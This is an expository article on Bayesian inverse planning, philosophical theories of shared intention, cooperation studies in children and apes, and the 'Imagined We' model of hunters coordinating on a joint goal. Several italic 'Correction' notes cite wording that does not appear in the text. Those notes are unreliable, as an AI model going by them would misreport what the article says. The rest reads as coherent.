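# Bayesian theory of mind and shared intention in multi-agent cooperation

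## Inferring one agent's goal from its actions

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict what others do by attributing mental states to them. In an example from *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019), someone walks towards the office kitchen with a mug, and an onlooker concludes that she wants coffee and believes there is some, even if the onlooker knows that it has just run out. Bayesian theory of mind is a mathematical account of such inferences. It starts with a model of how a roughly rational agent turns beliefs and desires into actions, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given evidence, to infer the beliefs and desires from the actions. Baker (2012) set out the framework under that name in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Later researchers applied the same method to cooperation by treating a group as if it were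 one agent with one mind.

### The parts of a modelled agent

A *state* is a description of everything relevant about the world at one moment. In a maze, it includes the positions of the walls, the objects and the agent. An *action* is something the agent can do to change the state. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, minus a penalty for what it takes to get there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. States, actions, the effects of actions, and rewards or penalties together make up a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

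Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used about the simplest version. Their agent lives on a grid and can stay put or move in eight directions. Staying put or taking a straight step costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2, until the agent reaches its goal and the costs stop. The best plan is therefore the shortest route. The formalism is much more general, and the paper also sketches it for golf, where the state includes the hole, the score and the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot costs 1.

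The mind of such an agent has up to three parts. Its *beliefs* are a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. Its *desires* are the utilities it attaches to outcomes. Its *intention* is the goal or plan it has settled on, given its beliefs and desires. If the agent can see everything, its beliefs match the facts, and an observer only has to infer its goal. If it can see only part of the world, its decision problem is best modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and an observer has to infer what the agent believes as well as what it wants.

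### From mind to action and back again

The forward model runs from a mind to behaviour. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility, counting the whole plan that follows from it. Real agents dither and slip, so the models use soft-max choice, under which better actions are more probable without being certain:

P(action | mind, environment) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

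The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all available actions gives the probabilities. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the same rule, but with a minus sign in the exponent because it uses the cost of the best remaining plan instead of its utility.

The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. At β = 0 every action gets the same weight, exp(0) = 1, so the agent chooses at random and its actions carry no information about its mind. When β is very large, the agent almost certainly takes the best action.

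The observer has the opposite problem, with the actions in plain view and the goal hidden. Bayes' rule turns the forward model around:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of each goal before the observer sees any actions. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, the probability of these actions given that goal, which the forward model supplies. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after the evidence. Inferring goals this way is called inverse planning. Baker and colleagues drew a lasting comparison with vision: computer graphics computes images from scenes, so seeing is inverse graphics, and understanding an action is likewise planning in reverse. Both problems are ill-posed because many scenes fit one image and many goals fit one path, so the observer must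 also rely on the prior.

*Correction to the paragraph above: the words from "Baker and her co-authors" to "later users, but" are a drafting slip and should be deleted, so that the sentence begins "The comparison that Baker and colleagues draw with vision has stuck".*

A small case shows the arithmetic. An agent stands in a corridor with goal A at one end and goal B at the other. At each step it moves towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The observer starts with even odds and sees two steps towards A. If the goal is A, the likelihood of those steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is B, the likelihood is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The even prior cancels, and the posterior for A is

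0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941

Each step towards A multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, so two steps take them from 1:1 to 16:1. An observer who gave A a prior probability of 0.2 would reach 0.8 after the same two steps. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the same update in logarithmic form, adding a term for the latest action to a term for the evidence from earlier steps.

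The figure of 0.8 is a soft-max choice probability with β ≈ 1.39, if a step towards the goal is worth one unit of utility more than a step away. With β = 3 the two steps would bring the posterior for A to 0.998, and with β = 0 it would stay at 0.5. However, a high β makes a path with one step each way very improbable under either goal, which leaves the observer without a good explanation for it.

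The observer can also use the posterior to predict the agent's next step. To do so, the observer averages the probability of a step towards A under each goal, weighted by the posterior probability of that goal, which gives 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2, or about 0.76.

### Tests on people's goal judgements

In 2009, Baker and colleagues used animated mazes to test whether people reason in anything like this way. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched "aliens" move across a grid that contained three marked goals and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused midway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. There were 99 of these stimuli. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien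 would take from a new starting place.

The researchers compared several priors over goals. The simplest allowed one fixed goal, another let the goal change along the way, and a third allowed a subgoal, such as an errand on the way home. They compared these with a heuristic that uses only the last move and picks the object the agent has just stepped towards. The table gives the cross-validated correlation between each model's inferences and people's average judgements, with parameters fitted on some stimuli and the model scored on others.

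| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in retrospect | Prediction of a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 is less impressive given that the crude heuristic scored 0.96. On most paths the last move points at the right goal, so any sensible method gets the answer. Trials where the methods disagree are more informative. When the alien walks around the wall although a gap offered a shorter way to goal B, its next few moves fit A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they considered the route the alien had not taken. The heuristic doesn't take the earlier detour into account, so it rates the two goals about equally.

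No single prior fit best in every experiment, which is a problem for a theory of how people infer goals. Baker and colleagues suggested that people also infer what kind of goal someone has, and they found that the prior that best explained the aliens' movements in each experiment also best matched the participants' judgments. This explanation is reasonable, though they proposed it after the fact and based it on three experiments. The results do show that the choice of prior matters a good deal. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fit best with a low β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model.

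### Adding beliefs

The agent in those mazes could see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) instead used scenes that the agent could see only in part. In one, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was around the corner. No rule of the form "he wants what he walks towards" can produce that answer, because there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

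For a single action, the model breaks the inference into factors:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The agent starts with beliefs and desires in a particular situation, sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs, and chooses an action by soft-max. The observer then looks for the combination of beliefs, desires and situation that makes the observed action probable.

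In the first experiment, the researchers analysed 16 people's ratings of how much the agent liked each truck and what it had believed about the hidden spot, across 73 scenarios. In the second, which had 19 scenarios, 176 people had to work out where three food carts stood only from the path of an agent who could see them. Of the three comparison models, one assumed that the agent's beliefs were always true, one assumed that walking took no effort, and one mapped motion cues directly onto ratings without modelling a mind.

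| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model's correlations in the first experiment rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs when averaged over seven basic types of scenario. The motion cues matched it on beliefs in individual scenarios, but only with ten fitted weights. In the second experiment, they fell well behind even with 48. I find the second experiment most convincing because nobody asked the participants about mental states, yet a model of the agent's mind predicted their answers best.

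*Correction to the last sentence above: for "I would put most weight on that second experiment, since" read "The second experiment is the stronger evidence, since".*

Once Baker and colleagues controlled for the type of scenario, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable correlation with people's desire ratings (0.066). The high overall correlation for desires therefore reflects differences between a few types of scenario. They also excluded five of the original 78 scenarios because the behaviour in them did not fit a rational agent, so the test covers only behaviour that the theory can interpret. The model is meant to predict what people infer, not the steps by which they infer it. People may also overestimate how rational others are, in which case the model could predict observers' inferences correctly even though those inferences are wrong about the agents.

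Pöppel and Kopp point out that earlier tests mostly used paths that the researchers had drawn by hand, often with parameters fitted to maximise the correlation. In their own study, people steered through mazes with varying amounts of information about the exits and the layout, and they tested how well different models predicted the moves. A full model that tracked every possible mental state at once quickly required too much computation, because Bayes' rule sums over all of them, and it did not necessarily predict better. Switching between simpler, specialised models took less computation and was more accurate. The basic approach has nonetheless carried over to richer actions. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw an action on a set of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the agent intended, or saw the start and the end and judged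 which action came first. GenEA, the inverse-planning style of model tested there, correlated with their answers at 0.88, higher than any alternative.

*Correction to the last two points above: the source describes GenEA as a model of goal and action inference, and "inverse-planning style of" should be deleted; its result supports the study of such inference in richer settings, not inverse planning specifically.*

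### The observer on the outside

In all these experiments, the observer watches the agent but cannot affect its path on the screen. Baker and colleagues describe this arrangement as non-recursive, meaning that the agent in the observer's model has no model of the observer. Baker also studied scenes in which agents chase or flee from one another, but people again judged the agents without taking part.

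Unlike an outside observer, a cooperator can influence the actions she is trying to interpret. Two people carry a sofa towards a house with a front door and a side door, and neither has said which to use, so each watches the other for a clue. If the first drifts towards the front door while she waits, the second may take this as evidence of her goal and turn that way. She may then take his turn as a sign of what he had wanted all along, even though he was responding to her own movement. They may not even have had a goal when they set out, whereas the formula for one agent assumes that a goal already exists and causes the actions. The formula gives the observer a posterior and a forecast, but has no term for the observer's own next move.

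## What makes an intention shared

The two people carrying the sofa might each intend that it go in through the front door without having a shared intention, which is an intention that several agents hold together to do something as a group. Most philosophers who write about acting together accept that matching intentions are not enough, but they disagree about what is missing. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) calls the simplest cases "modest sociality". In these cases a few people act together with nobody in charge, which includes two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor.

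### Why matching intentions are not enough

John Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) compares two cases. In one, people scattered around a park run to a central shelter because it has started to rain. In the other, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers are doing something together. An observer using inverse planning can't distinguish the cases by the movements, which fit both equally well, and has to rely on other evidence, such as the rain.

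Searle's other example concerns business school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand and believe that each of them will help humanity most by pursuing his own selfish interests. In one version, each graduate independently sets out to help humanity this way, knowing that the others will do the same. In the other, they make a pact on graduation day to help humanity together by this method. Their later careers might be identical, but only the graduates with the pact are acting together. Tieffenbach (2013) points out in *Invisible-hand explanations* that even the graduates without a pact have the same ultimate goal and know this about each other.

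Searle aimed the example at an analysis that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller published in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* summarises their conditions: a member intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. The graduates without a pact seem to meet all three conditions.

In an example from Margaret Gilbert, Jack and Sue are out for a walk together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but she would not be entitled to rebuke a stranger who happened to be walking beside her, even if they had both intended to keep the same pace. Gilbert argues that an account of shared intention has to explain this entitlement as well as the coordination.

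### Searle's we-intention

Searle's account starts from two constraints, which Ludwig (2007) quotes and accepts in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. The first is that society consists only of individuals, so there is no group mind. The second is that what a person intends cannot depend on whether he is right about the world. Searle argues that no set of ordinary individual intentions adds up to a collective one, even with mutual beliefs added. He concludes that there is a special kind of intention, the we-intention, which exists in one person's head but has the form "we are doing this". A man who thinks he is helping someone push a stalled car has a we-intention even if he is hallucinating and nobody else is there.

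A person acts on a we-intention by doing their own part. When Jones stirs and Smith pours to make a hollandaise sauce, Jones intends that they mix the sauce by means of his stirring.

Ludwig objects that calling this a special kind of intention labels the problem more than it solves it. If someone joins you in pushing a car, your beliefs change, but it is hard to see why your intention should become a different kind of state. He also imagines three inmates of separate institutions, each of whom dreams that an angel has ordered them to help unknown partners blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. They escape, plant their explosives and, by coincidence, set them off at the same time. All three seem to have the we-intention that Searle describes, but they did not intentionally blow up the bridge together.

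Searle can reply that he is describing what each participant has in mind, and that sharing an intention also requires other real people with matching we-intentions. This answers the case of the hallucinated helper. It answers the bridge case less well, because the other people there exist and Searle does not say how their intentions must be related.

On Ludwig's alternative account, people share an intention when each of them intends that they all bring something about by following a plan they share. He illustrates the need for a shared plan with two house painters who prefer the same brand of paint but each believe the other will refuse to use it. Each secretly refills the other's can with that brand. Both get what they intended, but they don't intentionally use the paint together, because each was trying to trick the other.

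### Bratman's interlocking plans

Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary intentions. For two people and a joint activity J, such as painting a house, the main conditions are:

1. Each has an intention of the form "I intend that we J".
2. Each intends that they do so in accordance with, and because of, both of their intentions, through sub-plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

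Sub-plans mesh if they can all be carried out together. If you plan to paint the whole house purple and I plan to paint it green, we do not yet share an intention to paint it. Our plans need not be identical, though. For example, I may not care who buys the brushes. The second condition also rules out my intending that "we" go to New York and doing this by locking you in the trunk of my car, because your intention plays no part in that plan.

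David Velleman raised a difficulty about the first condition. To intend something is to settle whether it will happen, so I can only intend what I think is up to me. But whether we dine together is partly up to you. Bratman replies that I can intend something that depends on matters outside my control if I can reasonably predict them. I can intend to work on my tan at the beach this afternoon if I have good reason to expect sun, and I can intend that we have dinner together if I have good reason to expect that you will intend it too.

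One worry about Bratman's reply is that it treats a partner as something to predict, like the weather. Velleman prefers conditional intentions, in which each person intends to do J if the other does. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it then seems just as reasonable for both to do nothing. The sofa carriers have the same trouble when each waits for the other to choose a door. Bratman's reply at least gives them a way to start, if one of them can predict what the other will do. Inverse planning is a method for making such predictions.

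### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two neighbours get separate notes saying a meeting has moved to six o'clock. Both know the new time, but neither knows that the other does. If someone announces the change while they are together, each hears it and sees the other hear it, and the new time becomes common knowledge. Mutual belief has the same structure, except that the beliefs may be false.

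Developmental psychologists study a perceptual version of this, joint attention, in which two individuals both know they are attending to the same thing. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, describes an experiment he ran with Wouter Wolf. A child or an ape came into a room where a human was watching a video and watched it too. In one condition the human looked at the newcomer just as the video began, and in the other only after it had ended. Children later chose to be closer to the human if the human had looked at them at the start, but the timing made no difference to the chimpanzees.

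Shared intention may not always require mutual belief that everyone will do their part. Ludwig imagines two criminals who agree on a cover story and are then arrested and questioned separately. Under pressure, each comes to believe that the other will probably confess, but both stick to the story. They carry out their plan together even though neither expects the other to do his part. A defender of Bratman could answer that they agreed on the plan openly, so their intention was common knowledge when they formed it, and they have lost only their confidence in each other. Even if so, a shared intention can survive considerable doubt about whether the other person will follow through.

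### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that shared intentions do not consist of personal ones, and that an adequate account must meet three criteria. Under the disjunction criterion, people can share an intention without each having a matching personal one. If two hikers have agreed to climb to the top of a hill and one privately decides to turn back halfway, they still share the intention until he speaks up. The concurrence criterion is that nobody can change or cancel the intention alone, unless the participants have some special understanding. The obligation criterion is that each person owes it to the others to act in accordance with the intention.

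On Gilbert's account, people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend "as a body" to do something. Roughly, they must together act as much like a single agent with that intention as possible. A joint commitment begins when everyone openly expresses readiness for it, and it ends only when everyone agrees to end it. Gilbert treats joint commitment as a basic notion that cannot be broken down into personal commitments. The idea of emulating one agent reappears in the Imagined We, where each member infers that agent's mind.

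Bratman's main counterexample is a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together. The plunderer has no obligation to look harder for loot, because nobody can be obliged to do his part in something so wrong. Bratman concludes that people can share an intention without owing each other anything. When they do have obligations, he explains them by a general moral principle against disappointing expectations one has deliberately created.

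Gilbert replies that these obligations are not moral ones but are owed to particular people. Jack owes it to Sue to keep to a suitable pace, and only Sue can release him from that obligation. Gilbert accepts that such obligations exist even between partners in crime, and even when one partner has coerced the other into joining. Her position is consistent, but many philosophers find it too strong, particularly the rule that nobody may withdraw alone. Abraham Roth has proposed a weaker commitment that is still owed to the partner but allows either person to withdraw alone. Gilbert's critics also find her account circular, because openly exchanging expressions of readiness already seems to be something people do together.

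### Tuomela's we-mode and I-mode

Tuomela later moved away from the analysis that Searle had attacked and distinguished two ways of taking part in a group. Someone in the *I-mode* acts as a private person, for her own reasons, which may include wanting the group to do well. Someone in the *we-mode* acts as a group member, for a reason that belongs to the group. We-mode members are collectively committed to their goal, and it counts as satisfied for one of them only if it is satisfied for all. Two flatmates are in the I-mode if they clean the kitchen because each likes it clean and expects the other to do half. They are in the we-mode if they clean it because they have decided as a group to keep the place clean.

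The requirement of a group reason looks too demanding, because legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even though each side finds the other's motives unacceptable. Tuomela can reply that this is I-mode cooperation, which he regards as real but weaker, or that the legislators share the legislature's reason for passing laws and differ only in their private motives. The second reply may make a group reason too easy to find. The difference between the I-mode and the we-mode is clearer in how people deliberate. A we-mode member asks what *we* should do, a question that theories of team reasoning make precise.

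None of this requires a group to literally have a mind, although the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that some groups do. In a case based on his work, three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails just one criterion, and each names a different one, so every criterion gets two votes out of three. If the group follows its majority judgement on each criterion, it will take the train, even though all three members would have rejected it. Critics reply that the members' individual intentions to keep the group consistent can explain this. If they are right, it is enough to treat the group *as if* it were one agent.

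### Two definitions in logic

Artificial intelligence researchers wanted definitions they could build into software agents. Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes gave one in *On Acting Together* (1990), starting from the persistent goal of a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal when it believes that some outcome *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting it until it believes that *p* has been achieved, that *p* is impossible, or that *q*, the reason for pursuing *p*, no longer holds.

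Giving every member a persistent goal of this kind does not make a team. If one of the sofa carriers finds that the front door is locked, she can rationally drop the goal and walk away without a word. Levesque and his colleagues therefore define a *weak goal*. An agent has a weak goal to achieve *p* if it either has *p* as an ordinary goal, or believes that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant and has the goal of making this mutually believed. Two agents then have a *joint persistent goal* to achieve *p* if:

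1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it is impossible or that *q* has lapsed, they go on mutually believing that each has *p* as a weak goal.

Two people carrying a sofa have a joint intention if they have a joint persistent goal of carrying it in and mutually believe, while they do so, that they are doing it together. If one of them finds the door locked, she may stop trying to use it, but she now has the goal of telling her partner. The definition gives a precise account of persistence and explains why teammates keep each other informed. It does not fully capture the obligation Gilbert describes, because the carrier's goal of telling her partner is a fact about her and gives him no claim on her.

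Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996) focuses more on how a group divides up its work. Their theory of *SharedPlans* distinguishes intending *to* do something oneself from intending *that* something be the case, such as that a partner succeed. A recipe, in their theory, is a set of steps that together amount to doing an action. A group has a *full SharedPlan* for an action if its members mutually believe that they all intend that the group perform it, and mutually believe in the same complete recipe. For every step, some member or subgroup must also intend to carry it out and have a full plan for doing so. The others must believe that this member or subgroup can do the step, and must intend that it succeed.

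Few groups have all this when they start. A *partial SharedPlan* allows gaps in the recipe and steps that nobody has taken on yet, as long as the group is committed to filling them in. Members also intend that the others succeed, which explains why they help with parts that are not theirs. For example, someone at the front of the sofa kicks a rug out of the way so that the person at the back won't trip. The SharedPlans account is close to Bratman's interlocking plans, but it specifies the division of labour.

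Both theories define the state a team has to be in, but they explain much less about how a member works out the team's goal from a partner's ambiguous movements. In these definitions an agent either has a belief or lacks it, whereas the carrier who sees her partner drift towards the side door has only some evidence of what they are doing.

### Evidence from children and other apes

If joint commitment is part of ordinary human psychology, it should show when somebody breaks off a joint activity. In an experiment led by Felix Warneken, which Tomasello summarises, an adult played four cooperative games with 18-month-old children and with young human-raised chimpanzees, and then stopped for no apparent reason. The children tried to get the adult to resume. The chimpanzees ignored the adult and tried to reach the goal themselves. In a later study, children tried to re-engage the adult even when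 they could have played the same game alone, so they wanted more than help with the game.

Other experiments tested whether partners persist until both have their reward. When one of two chimpanzees unexpectedly got her reward halfway through a joint task, she nearly always took it and left. Children in the same position put off enjoying their reward and kept working until the other child had one too. Children also ask permission or excuse themselves before leaving a joint activity, and protest if a partner leaves without doing so.

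The best of these studies compare a social activity that began with an explicit agreement with one that a partner joined without any agreement, because a child might object to losing company whether or not anybody had made a commitment. The effect also depends on age. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison, in which an experimenter stopped playing after either joint or separate play. Three-year-olds, more than two-year-olds, made extra efforts to re-engage her after joint play.

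The evidence against shared intention in apes is weaker than it first appears. Warneken's result came from three chimpanzees aged 33 to 51 months. Heesen and colleagues had 18 adult bonobos and chimpanzees and five infant bonobos play tug-of-war with a human, using a garden hose. The adults had to hold back their strength to keep the game going. When their partner dropped the hose, more than 60% of the adults signalled to him or her on their first trial, while none of the infants did. Age may therefore explain some of the earlier chimpanzees' failure, although the infant bonobos also played in a different setting from the adults, inside the cage and mostly with their human surrogate mothers. The study had no condition in which ape and human played separately, so the adults may have felt committed to their partner or just wanted the game to resume.

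Natural behaviour provides similar evidence. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, distinguish the feeling of obligation from the process of signalling by which partners enter and leave a joint activity. They examined 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive apes. Bonobos exchanged looks or signals before 90% of their interactions and chimpanzees before 69%. Exit phases occurred in 92% of bonobo interactions and 86% of chimpanzee interactions, but the researchers counted an exit phase even if only one partner looked or signalled, so these figures do not show that the animals usually agreed to stop.

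Tomasello had already considered findings that bonobos return to the same partner after an interruption, and he argues that they may simply prefer grooming a companion to being alone. To show commitment, a partner has to give something up to keep the activity going, or recognise in some other way that it owes the other something. The tug-of-war does not meet that standard either. But Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, warn that researchers have based their standards largely on Western children. One study they review compared infants from three human and three chimpanzee settings and found no feature of joint attention unique to humans.

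Coordination alone is poor evidence of shared intention, as group hunting shows. Chimpanzees surround monkeys in the trees, and each hunter takes the others' movements into account. Tomasello compares this with an experiment in which two chimpanzees had to give up their raisins to get bananas together. One usually set off first and the other followed, without any signal beforehand. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they did much worse, but they still did not call or gesture before leaving the raisins.

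Tomasello concludes that the chimpanzees had no joint goal in advance. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) argue in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency* that cooperative behaviour varies enormously and that some forms of joint action do not need complex cognition. On their view, a hunt coordinated by leading and following could still be joint action. The dispute is partly about what to call joint, but it matters for modelling because a model that reproduces only successful coordination could be describing followers who have no idea of a "we".

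### What a formal model must reproduce

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate hold both that collective intentions are irreducible and that individuals own them, and try to make the two claims compatible. Together with the cases above, this gives a formal model four things to reproduce:

- A collective goal: the group pursues something as a group, which differs from several people pursuing the same thing separately.
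- Ownership by individuals: every belief and intention belongs to some member, who may be wrong about the others.
- Persistence: members keep to the goal through interruptions and temptations, until it is achieved or they have a reason to drop it that the others can know about.
- Mutual obligation: members owe each other their parts, so that a partner who leaves without a word has done something wrong.

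## Modelling a group as one imagined agent

If two people carrying a sofa have not agreed which door to use, they have no joint goal to infer. In the Imagined We, a model from Tao Gao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, each carrier reasons as if a single agent controlled them both. Each infers what that agent is trying to do, does her own part, and revises that inference after seeing what they both did. The agent is imaginary, so the method depends on both carriers imagining roughly the same one.

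### One controller, several bodies

*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from an ideal case in which the single agent is a real central controller. It has access to everything the members know and directs them as if they were its limbs, so they don't need to communicate.

Mathematically, the controller is an ordinary planning agent in a larger Markov decision process. The state includes every member's position and anything else that matters, such as where the prey are. Each action is a joint action, which specifies what every member does at one time step. A hunter that can stand still or move in eight directions has 9 actions, so a controller of two such hunters chooses among 9 × 9 = 81 joint actions, and a controller of three chooses among 729.

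The controller's joint policy can use the same soft-max rule as before:

P(joint action | joint goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the joint action)

The only changes are that an action now involves several bodies and the utility belongs to the group. Because the controller evaluates the hunters' moves together, it can choose moves that would be pointless for a lone hunter. If a deer runs into a dead-end lane, for example, the best plan may be to send one hunter in and leave the other at the entrance.

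Stacy and colleagues computed a controller of this kind for a small grid game using value iteration, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The result gave them an upper bound on what two separate agents could earn in the game, since the controller had perfect information and chose the moves of both agents, with no need to predict either one.

### Taking the controller away

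In the model, each member imagines the mind of a controller who sees the whole task and directs everyone, including her. The controller exists only as the separate copies in members' heads. This fits Searle's two constraints on collective intention, because it requires no group mind and a member could have her copy even if she had mistaken a shadow for a partner.

Stacy and colleagues write the prior over the imagined mind as a product:

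P(mind of we) = P(beliefs of we) × P(desires of we) × P(intentions of we | beliefs of we, desires of we)

For a pair of hunters, the beliefs might be about whether there is a deer behind the ridge, the desires might be about how much a deer is worth compared with a hare, and the intention is which animal to go after. The intention depends on both beliefs and desires, since it makes little sense to pursue a deer that "we" think is not there. The prior treats beliefs and desires as independent, so wanting a deer does not make it any more probable that "we" believe there is one.

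Only public information goes into the copy. If one hunter has glimpsed a deer that her partner could not have seen, she leaves it out of what "we" believe until she lets him know. She leaves it out even though she knows it is there, because her copy is supposed to match her partner's rather than describe the world as accurately as possible, and he can't include a deer he has never seen.

The group's hunting games are simpler because all the players can see the whole field. Zhao (2023), in *Imagined We*, a master's thesis from the same group, points out that the only uncertainty left is which prey "we" should keep pursuing. The inference then reduces to an update over joint goals:

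P(goal | joint action) ∝ P(joint action | goal) × P(goal)

Every term is also conditional on the environment, and Zhao writes this condition out. P(goal) is the prior over group goals, which might be uniform or favour prey that are closer or worth more.

Baker and colleagues applied the same form of Bayes' rule to one agent walking through a maze, but two hunters may have no joint goal yet when they take their first step. Zhao accepts that there is no ground truth about "We" for the hunters to discover. They infer what "we" want from what "we" have done, then make the inference true by acting on it, a process Zhao calls bootstrapping.

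### The loop

Each member goes through the same steps, over and over:

1. Draw a joint goal at random from her current probabilities. If her copy gives prey 1 a probability of 0.7, she draws prey 1 seven times in ten.
2. Plan for everyone, as the controller would if it had that goal.
3. Carry out her own part of the plan.
4. Observe what all the members actually did, including herself.
5. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and go back to the first step.

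The second step gives her an action to take and an expectation about her partners. However, she can't make them follow the plan, and they may have drawn another goal and be following another plan.

The loop can use different planning methods. The first version searched a tree of possible moves. Zhao instead uses MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm in which each agent learns one neural network that chooses its actions and another that scores them while taking the other agents into account. Each hunter runs this planner with a single prey as the target and gets a joint action, made up of its own move and the moves it should expect from the others. The reward-sharing agents that Zhao uses for comparison also use MADDPG. They get the same reward for a catch but have no inferred goal to narrow the hunt to one prey.

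### Two hunters and two prey

A small example shows how two hunters can come to choose the same prey without agreeing beforehand. Ana and Ben stand in the middle of a narrow valley, with prey 1 at one end and prey 2 at the other. They can only catch an animal together, and the two animals are equally good, so both hunters start by giving each animal a probability of 0.5 of being the joint goal. Given a joint goal, each hunter steps towards that prey with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2, independently of the partner, so the probability of a joint step is the product of the probabilities of the two individual steps.

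| Joint step | Likelihood if the goal is prey 1 | Likelihood if the goal is prey 2 | Posterior for prey 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both towards prey 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.941 |
| Ana towards 1, Ben towards 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Ana towards 2, Ben towards 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Both towards prey 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.059 |

The posterior of 0.941 is the same as an outside observer would reach after watching one agent take two steps in the same direction, because the formula in this example does not depend on which agent takes each step. Ana's own step counts as evidence about the joint goal, with the same weight as Ben's.

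At the start, each hunter is equally likely to draw either prey, and steps towards the one it draws. They both go towards prey 1 a quarter of the time, both towards prey 2 a quarter of the time, and split half the time. A split leaves the posterior even, so they try again. They are unlikely to be stuck for long, because the chance of five splits in a row is about 3%.

If both hunters step towards prey 1, both copies then give it a probability of 0.941. Each hunter's next step is therefore towards prey 1 with probability 0.765, the same as for the single agent in the corridor. They draw their goals separately, so the probability that both step towards prey 1 is 0.765 × 0.765 = 0.585, and the probability that both step towards prey 2 is 0.055. Otherwise they split and the posterior stays at 0.941. A second joint step towards prey 1 raises it to 0.996, while a joint step towards prey 2 returns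 it to 0.5. If the hunt could go on forever, the posterior would have only about a 9% chance of ever returning to 0.5 after that first joint step.

Chance breaks the tie, through the goals the hunters draw and the noise in their steps, and the update reinforces the result. For example, Ana might draw prey 1 and Ben prey 2, but Ben might happen to step towards prey 1 anyway. Both copies of the posterior then go to 0.941 for prey 1. The posterior is wrong about the past, because the hunters had no common goal when they took that step.

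The same posterior is better for predicting the future. Comparing Ana and Ben with a pair under a real controller shows how much better. At each step, the controller draws one goal for both members of that pair from the same probabilities.

| Joint steps towards prey 1 so far | Posterior for prey 1 | Both step towards prey 1: real controller | Both step towards prey 1: separate copies | They split: real controller | They split: separate copies |
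|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.250 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.605 | 0.585 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.320 | 0.323 |

Ana and Ben would forecast the same figures from their own copies as those for the real controller, since each assumes that a single goal directs both bodies. At first they overestimate how well they will coordinate. After two joint steps, their forecast is almost exactly right, and an outsider could hardly tell from their movements that no single controller is directing them.

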